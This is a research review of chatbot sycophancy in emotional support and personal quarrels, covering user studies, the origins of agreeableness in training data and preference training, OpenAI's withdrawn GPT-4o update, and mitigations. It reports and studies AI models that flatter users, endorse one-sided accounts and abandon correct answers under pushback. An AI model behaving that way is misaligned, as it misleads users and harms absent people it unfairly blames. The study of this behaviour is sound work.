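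Vecchione and colleagues studied eighteen volunteers, who may be unusually reflective about their habits, so we can't tell from their study how common any of this is. They also say they began with the view that current regulation is inadequate. But their account fits a pattern in a survey of 1,343 users in seven countries by Amat-Lefort and colleagues. Among educated and better-off users, those who trusted chatbots more used them more for emotional support. Among older and poorer users, trust made no such difference, and practical benefits such as constant availability mattered instead. People with fewer options apparently use chatbots whether or not they trust them.

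The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for treatment. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in mental health care, uses as its central example a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, in 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After a month, Therabot users had significantly fewer symptoms than people on a waiting list, and the improvement was still there after two months. A chatbot can also lead people towards human help, as well as away from it. In a similar trial with 60 people, 93% of the chatbot group entered professional care within three months, compared with 70% of the control group.

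Participants in both trials knew whether they had received the chatbot, and hope alone can improve how people rate their symptoms. A more important limitation for everyday support is that Therabot was built and tested to treat specific disorders. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini weren't built for therapy, and no clinical trial supports the way most people use them. Therabot's results show that talking to a language model can help people in distress, but not that any given model will, especially one that tends to agree with whatever the user says about a boyfriend.

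### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement about whether chatbots harm or help arises because studies compare chatbots with different alternatives. The table groups the main studies by the comparison they made.

| Chatbot compared with | Study | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that disapproves | Cheng and colleagues | Does it matter whether the chatbot approves of what the user did? |
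| A neutral chatbot | Ibrahim and colleagues | What does active agreement add to an otherwise similar conversation? |
| A chatbot conversation about hobbies | Luettgau and colleagues | Does discussing a problem with AI help more than discussing something pleasant? |
| A human therapist | Trial of the chatbot Friend | Is a chatbot as good as intensive therapy? |
| A waiting list | Trial of Therabot | Is a purpose-built chatbot better than no treatment yet? |
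| Other ways or amounts of using a chatbot | Fang and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues | Which users change most, and does the design matter? |

Almost everything known about one-sidedness comes from the first two rows. That evidence supports a fairly strong claim that developers could design something better for users' relationships than constant agreement, but not the claim that people would be better off with no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but that group completed only the first and last surveys. The researchers measured satisfaction with social life during the three weeks, so on that measure they could compare the agreeable AI only with other AIs. People who use an agreeable chatbot might be less satisfied than people who use a neutral one, yet no worse off than if they had used neither.

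Comparisons between chatbots and real people are the rarest. In the *Science* experiments, AI also wrote the replies presented as coming from a person. The trial of the chatbot Friend, which Cavalera and colleagues also summarise, involved 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones. Some had daily support from the chatbot, and the others had three hour-long sessions a week with a psychologist. Anxiety fell in both groups, but more with the psychologist. That result is useful where psychologists are available, but after a late-night row the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a friend or nobody, and none of these studies compared a chatbot with either after a quarrel.

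People in the diary study could be right to value a chatbot even though the experiments show its habits to be harmful, because they were comparing it with nothing, while the experiments compared it with a better chatbot.

### Attachment and addiction

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that found neither attachment nor addiction had been proved, though reports about heavy users often mention both. A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies from 2010 to 2025 of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and compared what each had measured with strict psychological definitions.

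Someone who is attached in that strict sense wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Addiction requires losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. Many studies measured something milder. In one study from the review, 90% of students who used the companion app Replika reported loneliness, and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. These figures don't show whether the students would suffer without it.

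The review concludes that researchers have not shown attachment or addiction, but this does not rule either out. It covered few studies, some of them about physical robots or scripted chatbots that have little in common with ChatGPT. The team had also lost the records of its original literature search and had to check its sources again, so its list of studies is not exhaustive. Another review from 2026, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, notes that no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists. Researchers often adapt their criteria from gaming or social media, so a high score on a scale of "problematic use" is at most a warning sign.

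After a week of use, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a low average score for emotional dependence, 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores for problematic use were even closer to the minimum. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older study in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and did not regard it as a friend at the end. Mitsuku was much more limited than today's chatbots, so that result may not apply to them.

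But averages can hide a few people in difficulty. One man in the diary study had built a romantic persona in ChatGPT over several months. He knew it was a program, but his heart rate still went up when he talked to it. When he cut back from several hours at a time, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal", and when OpenAI removed the model behind the persona, he felt the company had "lobotomized" her. Other participants recorded sessions of up to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked. Use on that scale is far outside what researchers observed in the four-week trial.

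It is still uncertain who is most at risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, reports that studies have linked dependence or problematic use to loneliness, trust in the chatbot, emotional conversations and treating the chatbot as a person. Such links can run in either direction, since loneliness may lead to heavy use or result from it. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week study that the milder effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. Severe dependence may therefore be a separate problem, confined to a small and partly recognisable group, while a slight drift away from friends and family could affect almost anyone who regularly confides in an agreeable chatbot.

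## Where in training does the tendency to agree come from?

Chatbots take people's side partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people rate agreeable replies higher and are more willing to come back for them. But when researchers followed three families of small models through training, they found that most of the tendency to agree was in place before preference training began. Later stages strengthened it in some cases and weakened it in others.

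### The usual explanation

In the classic form of preference training, developers use people's comparisons of replies to train a separate reward model, which predicts which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the reward model. If raters even slightly favour replies that agree, the reward model learns to score those replies higher, and the chatbot learns to agree more.

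The best-known evidence for this comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

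In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy rose during the preference training of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Later accounts often leave out that two forms fell when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, and that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its preference training began. Because of that earlier sycophancy, the researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

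Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, where each reply's weight grows exponentially with its reward:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing replies − average weight of other replies) / average weight of all replies

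Here p is the share of replies that agreed before preference training. Preference training raises agreement only if agreeing replies have the higher average weight. If an earlier stage has already made a model very agreeable, preference training can increase agreement only slightly. For example, if agreeing replies carry 1.65 times the weight of the others, a model that agreed half the time will then agree 62% of the time, but one that agreed 90% of the time will only reach 94%.

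### The update OpenAI withdrew

The most public case of a model becoming too agreeable fits the usual explanation fairly well. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had been flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

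The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

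OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a similar reason. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the replies, so it was unlikely to reveal that they liked them for the wrong reasons.

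This account is limited as evidence because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how recent its data was, and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI also called the account an early assessment.

### Following three models through training

Outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT at each stage of training, but some developers release a copy of their model after every stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families released this way: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Each copy took three tests of sycophancy, one of which used the advice questions and Reddit posts from *ELEPHANT* to measure social sycophancy.

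The table shows how often OLMo 3's replies displayed each behaviour in that test. The last column shows the results after a further training stage, in which developers reward the model for solving tasks with checkable answers.

| OLMo 3 | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings (advice questions) | 47.1% | 83.9% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
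| Avoids direct guidance (advice questions) | 58.8% | 89.0% | 87.7% | 89.8% |
| Validates feelings (posts whose writers Reddit blamed) | 19.6% | 74.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Accepts the user's framing (statements with built-in assumptions) | 86.2% | 88.8% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| **Social sycophancy score (average)** | **52.9%** | **83.9%** | **87.9%** | **86.8%** |

The score rose by 31 points during supervised fine-tuning and by 4 during preference training. In the other two families, it also rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, from 41.2% to 76.6% for SmolLM3 and from 47.5% to 74.5% for Tülu 3, and then fell slightly during preference training. Across the three tests and three families, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

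The starting scores are uncertain because a model that has only been pretrained often gives incoherent replies. Yang and colleagues scored only the coherent ones, which for OLMo 3 were between 15% and 36% of the total, depending on the set of questions. If they had counted every reply, OLMo 3's starting score would have been about 37%, and the increase during supervised fine-tuning would have been even larger.

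However, the average is a weaker measure of taking sides than its name suggests. Two of its four parts measure emotional validation, which a chatbot can offer without endorsing anything. Those parts, along with avoiding direct guidance, account for nearly all of the jump. Accepting the user's framing is closer to endorsement, and OLMo 3 did that in 86% of its coherent replies right after pretraining. It may have learned this from ordinary text, where people usually respond to a question without disputing its assumptions.

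On posts whose writers Reddit had blamed, preference training made OLMo 3 validate feelings more often (from 74% to 88%) but accept the writer's framing less often (from 88% to 71%), a change that the average does not show. Of the three model families, only OLMo 3's replies became both more comforting and less one-sided after this training.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the test that tells the same quarrel from both sides. OLMo 3 cleared both people in 81% of pairs after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. SmolLM3's rate fell from 71% to 47% before ending at 61%. Tülu 3 cleared both people in at least 97% of pairs after every stage following pretraining, so it was probably giving nearly everyone the same verdict without weighing the story. Of the measures used, this one comes closest to measuring whether a chatbot sides with its user, and it also suggests that the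 tendency was well established before preference training. But these small models judge quarrels so poorly that their results are weak evidence about leading models.

### Scoring the training data

To find out which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction for sycophancy in each finished model's activations, with a method similar to the one Ogasawara and colleagues had used on Llama 2. Their 450 questions each described a person's background and opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with the person. The average difference in activations between the agreeing and the disagreeing answers, scaled to length 1, gave the direction v. They then scored samples of training text from each stage:

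score = (average activations for the text − average for all the training text) · v

The dot stands for a dot product, which here measures how far the text's activations lie in the direction of sycophancy. A positive score means the text is more "sycophantic" than the model's average training text.

Text from supervised fine-tuning and from preference training had similar scores. The averages were identical for SmolLM3, higher for supervised fine-tuning in Tülu 3 and higher for preference training in OLMo 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every model family came from supervised fine-tuning. Many of these datasets contained personas, named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

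The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive but not causal. They did not retrain the models without the high-scoring datasets, which would show whether those datasets mattered. The direction may also capture something other than sycophancy, such as a cheerful tone. When the researchers pushed the models' activations along it, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became much more sycophantic, but OLMo 3 hardly changed.

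The number of examples is a poor guide to how much preference training influences a model. The model learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected reply, so a small but consistent difference could matter more than the amount of text. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones.

### Learning to agree from neutral data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in the same OLMo 3 model. When the model answered a factual question correctly, they objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

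On a similar test of pushback, Yang and colleagues had found that the rate at which the model gave way rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The test's objections were harder to resist because they named a specific wrong answer and sometimes cited invented research. The model already gave way to most of them, which probably left less room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's tendency to give way to pushback to how its preference data was built, rather than to a preference for agreement. For about half of that data, the developers took every preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected reply from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models tend to write better replies, but they also often give way to pushback more, and in this pair the large model did so 22.5 times as often. OLMo 3 seems to have learned to give way as well as to write better replies. When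 the researchers trained the model on this half of the data alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The replies looked harmless. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred only 11% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not make the model less likely to give in to users. A developer could therefore inspect this data, find nothing wrong, and still train a model that gives in.

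Blank and colleagues tested only factual questions, so a model trained this way might not also be more willing to agree that an absent boyfriend is selfish. But the case against the usual explanation also has a gap. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the developers used another language model or a fixed rule, rather than people's judgments, to choose most of the preferred replies. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that this kind of preference training added little on their tests, but not what happens when a company trains on millions of ratings from its own users.

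### Do raters reward agreement when it is wrong?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examines human ratings directly. It first distinguishes warranted agreement, where the user's claim is sound, from unwarranted agreement, where the claim calls for correction or doubt. Many tests of sycophancy don't clearly separate the two. For instance, it would be unwarranted to agree with a woman who says her boyfriend's lateness entitles her to read his private messages.

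Their LLM judge first labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then placed the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers applied this judge to three collections of human comparisons. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

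| Gap, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters favoured agreement only slightly, and often where it was warranted, which is evidence against the idea that people simply like flattery. But this result comes mostly from examples about subjects other than morals or relationships. Only 13% of the HH-RLHF examples and 18% of those from Chatbot Arena contained a moral or interpersonal claim, while about nine in ten contained a factual one.

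The last row matters most for someone who brings a quarrel to a chatbot. It covers cases in which users misjudge how they or someone else behaved, and a reply that agrees can harm a person who is not there to object. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena was strongest in these cases. The researchers show figures only for slices with more than 100 comparisons and do not say how many this one had. If it had close to 100, the gap could be off by about 13 points either way but would still be well above zero.

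The row for contested claims may be even closer to everyday life. With only one side of the story, a judge can rarely establish that "he doesn't care about me" is invalid, and would more likely call it contested or unverifiable. For contested claims, raters leaned towards agreement in all three collections.

Who did the rating may explain much of the difference. Voters in Chatbot Arena compare replies to messages they wrote themselves, so they have a stake in the answer. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The collections also contain different questions and different models' replies, so the comparison can't show how much the raters mattered. It is still a reason to be cautious about training on thumbs-up ratings, because the person giving the rating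 is usually the one whose side the chatbot has taken.

Raters also preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. People who are venting often write that way, so a reward model may learn to agree most with users who give the most one-sided accounts. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings to see how much of this preference it would learn.

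### When a language model does the rating

Developers increasingly use language models to rate replies during training, and the written criteria these models use can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria were plainly a problem, such as an instruction under social harmony to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

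For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one version of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that stressed the value and another with criteria that stressed its opposite. They then tested the models on SycoDrift, their set of about 3,300 messages that invite unwarranted agreement. The versions trained to follow the values agreed when they shouldn't have 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The versions trained to follow the value had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. A model trained with neutral criteria had a rate of 37.9%, so stressing these values added only about 2 points to what ordinary training produced.

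The effect is modest, and the researchers picked values because they were likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. But the gap was still growing when training stopped after 1,000 steps, so longer training might widen it. Criteria for empathy therefore need to specify that a reply can acknowledge feelings without accepting the user's account. Otherwise a judge may reward both, much as training on warm rewrites made models more willing to accept mistakes.

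### A profile of the user

Training does not fully explain why chatbots agree with people. Many chatbots now remember their users, and the company may place a short profile of the user before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user.

A matching profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Across all 14 models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The total increase fell to 2.4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the question.

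The seven-point difference probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. The people were synthetic, and the researchers wrote each message to exploit something in that person's background, such as their politics or their pride in being rational. The judge also somewhat overcounted unwarranted agreement. In a check against three human raters, it disagreed with the majority 24 times, and each time it had flagged unwarranted agreement where the majority had not. This bias affects the absolute rates more than the difference a profile makes.

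Still, the result matters for people who confide in the same chatbot for months. If the chatbot has stored a note that a woman values loyalty and that her boyfriend has let her down before, it may be more likely to give the worst interpretation of his latest evening out. Those notes would come from her account of earlier quarrels. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

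### What this means for commercial chatbots

Yang and colleagues' results show that a model can become sycophantic without preference training, at least in the model families they tested. Human preferences could still be a cause, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning. A small model may therefore learn from that text a habit that human raters encouraged in a larger one. The researchers acknowledge that they could not trace this. As a first check, they scored one collection of human preferences and found it less sycophantic than the text used in either training stage, but this measures the replies, not what the chatbots' own users reward.

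Commercial models are far larger and go through more training stages, and their makers rarely describe the rewards they use. OpenAI has said that it fine-tunes its models on example replies written by people or by existing models, so its models could pick up agreeableness in the same way. But the GPT-4o case suggests that a change in rewards can also make a commercial model noticeably more agreeable within a single update. The most likely explanation is that example replies establish a supportive, accommodating style and later rewards determine how far it extends to taking the user's side. No one outside the companies can currently check this for the chatbots most people use.

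Each finding suggests a different fix. If the example replies are the source, developers need to change them before preference training begins, because better ratings would come only after the model had learned from those replies. Blank and colleagues' results suggest checking which models write the preferred and rejected replies, since reading the replies may not reveal the problem. The human ratings suggest that developers should look closely at comparisons about other people's conduct, where raters can strongly prefer agreement even if the overall average looks reassuring. Because a profile is used when the model replies, a company could leave it out when someone asks who was right in a quarrel, without retraining the model.

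## Can warnings, instructions or product design solve the problem without retraining?

Warnings, instructions and product design have so far only partly solved the problem. In a large experiment, a label warning that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong made users trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably change how sure they were that they were right. Instructions to the model can help more, though people are unlikely to type them in the middle of a quarrel. Proposed design changes are promising, but there is less evidence for them.

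### A label above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people who had been through a dispute, such as one about excluding someone. Each of them discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the chat:

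- The plain disclosure said that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The agreement warning said that it was AI and might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The full warning added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations. A dash means no reliable difference.

| | Plain disclosure | Agreement warning | Full warning |
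|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | – | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | – | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | – | – | – |
| Feeling in the right | – | – | – |
| Repair intention | – | – | – |

The last two rows matter most for the other person in the dispute. A large benefit from the warnings is very unlikely, but a smaller one that still matters is possible. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and their data are consistent with either warning making people less sure they were right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20.

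The *Science* experiments had found that agreement influences people more when they think the adviser is objective, so making the chatbot seem less objective should reduce its influence. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is probably too small to change much else. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that the influence may come from feeling understood, which the labels didn't change, or that people assume a general warning applies to others. The woman whose boyfriend came home two hours late could believe the banner and still think that he was late.

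According to the same paper, recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI have focused on plain disclosure, which changed nothing the researchers measured. Such a rule might still stop someone from mistaking a chatbot for a person. But if lawmakers want to protect users' judgement or relationships, they would do better to address how the chatbot replies. The experiment covered only one conversation per person, and some of the proposals are mainly about minors. Explicit warnings might help over time by making people less inclined to come back, but the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

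### Asking for frankness

Users can ask a chatbot to be honest. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested how much one added line changes the replies of nine open-weight models. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, a plea for reassurance raised the rate at which the models cleared the writer by 15 percentage points, and a mention of distress raised it by 5. A request for an independent judgement lowered it by only 4 points, but the same request cut agreement by 20 points on short statements with built-in assumptions.

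Upset people are much more likely to plead for support than to ask a chatbot to disagree with them. Even users who know that chatbots flatter would have to ask for disagreement when they least want to hear it.

A company can add the instruction for the user. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a training method, but it also tests several instructions on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One was to consider other people whom the user's behaviour might affect and to answer objectively. On statements of harmful plans, this cut the action endorsement rate from 52% to 13%. On ordinary requests for advice, the rate fell only from 83% to 68%, compared with a human rate of 50%. The size of the second drop is uncertain because only about a hundred replies in each advice test took a clear stance.

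The researchers then had a program repeatedly revise the instruction's wording and keep any improvement, but it never found a version that beat the original prompt. Showing the model five human answers before each question didn't help either. An instruction seems to work best when the user's plan is plainly wrong, and quarrels between couples are rarely that clear.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that larger models can follow more delicate instructions, such as to be both honest and warm. Asking only for accuracy made the replies colder, and a company that tests only for agreement with users could easily ship the colder version.

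### Rewriting the message before answering it

Another approach changes what the model reads. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given all the versions. The models showed almost no sycophancy when responding to questions but much more when responding to statements, especially when the user expressed conviction.

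The team then had a model rewrite the statements before answering. The table shows how far each method reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from the paper's estimates:

reduction = 1 − e^(estimate with the method − estimate without it)

| Method | All statements | Statements in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% | 50% |
| Having it turn the statement into a question, then answer | 62% | Not tested |
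| Having a separate model write the question | 81% | Not tested |
| Having it change "I" to "the user", then answer | Not tested | 21% |

Both ways of turning a statement into a question worked better than the direct instruction, and a company could apply either without the user doing anything. Changing the voice helped much less. One weakness of the test is that two of the models tested also did the grading. A larger problem for emotional support is that it used short claims rather than accounts of a quarrel.

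*Sweet Talkers*, a small student-led study by Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to doubt that rephrasing a message as a question makes chatbots less sycophantic. The researchers wrote 300 relationship problems as statements, conditionals, questions and commands, and found no systematic difference between the four forms in how sycophantic GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were. It mattered more whether the message presupposed that the user was right. This result is tentative, because the study's automatic judges often disagreed with human raters about whether a reply accepted the user's framing. But it is plausible, since a question like "Why does he never think about me?" still judges the boyfriend. A useful rewrite would have to remove that judgment, for example by asking what else might explain his behavior.

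Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried retelling the user's message in the third person. This apparently does little to get a clear stance from a model that rarely takes one. Qwen3-8B took a clear stance on 10% of the advice questions with the rewrite and 12% without it. Adding "Be critical" raised the figure to 25%.

Users can run a stronger test by telling the story from the other person's side. If the woman described the evening as her boyfriend might and the chatbot took his side too, she would have little reason to trust its first verdict. Models often side with both people when researchers test them with reversed stories. But an angry person may not write a fair version of her boyfriend's case, and even GPT-4o's rewrites often lost important details. Writing his side also requires her to imagine his point of view, which might help her more than the chatbot's answer.

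### Changing what the model assumes about the user

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, looked for the problem inside the model. They asked models what they took the user to want, and for messages about personal conflicts "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. They then found directions in the activations of two Llama models that tracked such assumptions, and weakened or strengthened an assumption while the model wrote its reply:

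adjusted activations = activations + α × direction

When the researchers used a negative α to weaken the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support, the replies became less validating. A general measure of reply quality fell by at most about 10%, but it fell by more than half when they pushed directly against sycophancy.

It is less clear that the replies became fairer. Adjusting the assumptions had only a small effect on whether the model accepted the user's framing, which is closer to taking sides than validating feelings is. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the validation measure counts acknowledging feelings as sycophancy, so a cold reply can score well. The assumption that a user wanted emotional support may also be less closely linked to validation in the reply than it first seemed. The correlation was 0.62 in the original study, but 0.31 when *Social Priors*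 (2026) repeated the comparison with another model.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the models' assumption is often mistaken because people want different things from AI than from each other. They showed people messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When the message was for another person, 94% of answers said the writer mainly wanted comfort or reassurance. When people imagined sending it to an AI, 58% said they would mainly expect that kind of support. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because one group was asked what the writer sought and the other what they would expect. Since 58% is still a majority, a chatbot that offered comfort in reply to such a message would be right more often than not.

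The researchers also warn against shifting every reply in the same direction. They suggest letting users see and correct the model's assumptions about them, perhaps on a dashboard, but have not tested how users would respond.

### Designs that bring in other people

At least one chatbot design takes input from both partners. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples used a chatbot together, and participants said it encouraged them to validate each other's feelings instead of fixating on who was right. Some thought its impartiality could help when a dispute was getting out of hand. These are participants' impressions, and the design works only if both partners agree to take part.

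With one user, the nearest equivalent is for the chatbot to ask about the absent person before giving any verdict, since agreeable replies in the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues mentioned that person less often. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a chatbot that asks questions, as an interviewer would, to help users reason through the situation, or one that includes several perspectives in its reply. They did not test either in their warning-label experiment. The answer to "Did he say why he was late?" would at least give the chatbot a fact it lacks. But questions can also prolong a conversation and, as one participant in the diary study found, add to the worry. Asking one or two questions before any judgement seems safer than ending every reply with one.

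Vecchione and colleagues list validation by default, constant responsiveness and weak ways to disengage among the features that kept people relying on chatbots. They argue that companies should be accountable for those design choices and the incentives behind them, as well as for single replies and the handling of crises. A chatbot could ask whether the woman has talked to her sister, or suggest leaving the matter until morning once the conversation starts to repeat itself. The interviews show why such features might be needed, but not whether they would help. A cheerful suggestion to call a friend could also make someone with nobody to talk to feel worse. Georgetown Law has proposed that companies add safeguards to their products, allow independent evaluation and publish what they do about sycophancy, which would help outsiders find out whether such features work.

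### Would users accept a less agreeable chatbot?

Companies have a commercial reason to keep chatbots agreeable, since users tend to prefer them that way. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how much user approval a company might lose by putting accuracy first. About 400 people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini to discuss policy questions or get help with emails. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was more accurate under pressure (82%, compared with 60% for the default). But users found it less respectful and satisfying than the other versions, and trusted it less than the default.

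In the same study, participants rated the two versions told to be more agreeable no higher than the default, which weakens the case for adding flattery. A company may therefore gain little by making its chatbot more sycophantic, but may lose users by making it less so. Neither task involved emotional support, where a blunt reply might put users off even more. The accuracy-first instruction is also only one way to reduce agreement, and a warmer approach might lose fewer users.

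The usual reply to this objection is that people may not choose on reflection what they enjoy in the moment. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than any other quality. The label experiment adds a little support, since people who knew about the chatbot's tendency to agree were less inclined to return to it. Continued use is also a poor sign of what people want when they can't afford a therapist, as was the case for some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed.

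But if a company may override users' requests in the name of their considered interests, it can present almost any preference of its own as being for their good. Adults are free to seek out a friend who always takes their side, and it is not obvious why they shouldn't have a chatbot that does the same. A chatbot that keeps urging people to see the other side could also harm someone whose partner is abusive. However, Turner and Eisikovits, in a 2026 paper cited by Choi and colleagues, argue for guardrails even when users are consenting adults, because sycophancy causes both moral harm and harm to what people believe.

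The paternalism objection is strongest against a chatbot that withholds comfort or steers people towards reconciliation. It is much weaker against one that declines to say whether the boyfriend cares, because the chatbot doesn't know. The chatbot can still offer the woman sympathy, help with packing and look up a lift to her sister's for the morning. The boyfriend also has an interest in how the chatbot describes him, and she cannot waive that for him.

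## Which training data and fine-tuning methods could correct the failures?

Retraining has reduced one-sided agreement more than warnings or instructions have. In the best-documented case, a small retrained model endorsed advice-seekers' actions at close to the human rate, but it also became more likely to blame people who were not at fault. Anthropic found about half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in its predecessor on a hard test of relationship conversations, though it can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data. Progress on the other main failure, advising before listening, is harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from conversations between language models.

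### The conversations behind the research

Much of the research on supportive dialogue builds on ESConv, a collection of typed conversations that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. Crowdworkers wrote both sides. The help-seekers described problems from their own lives, and the supporters first had to pass a course on supportive conversation. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. A typical conversation lasted 23 minutes and had about 30 messages. More than a third were about a break-up or trouble with friends, so the problems resemble those people now bring to chatbots.

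Before writing each message, the supporter picked a strategy from a list of eight. The table shows how often supporters picked each one, with invented examples of what they might write to the woman whose boyfriend came home two hours late.

| Strategy | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 21% | "What happened when he came in?" |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16% | "You'll find a way through this." |
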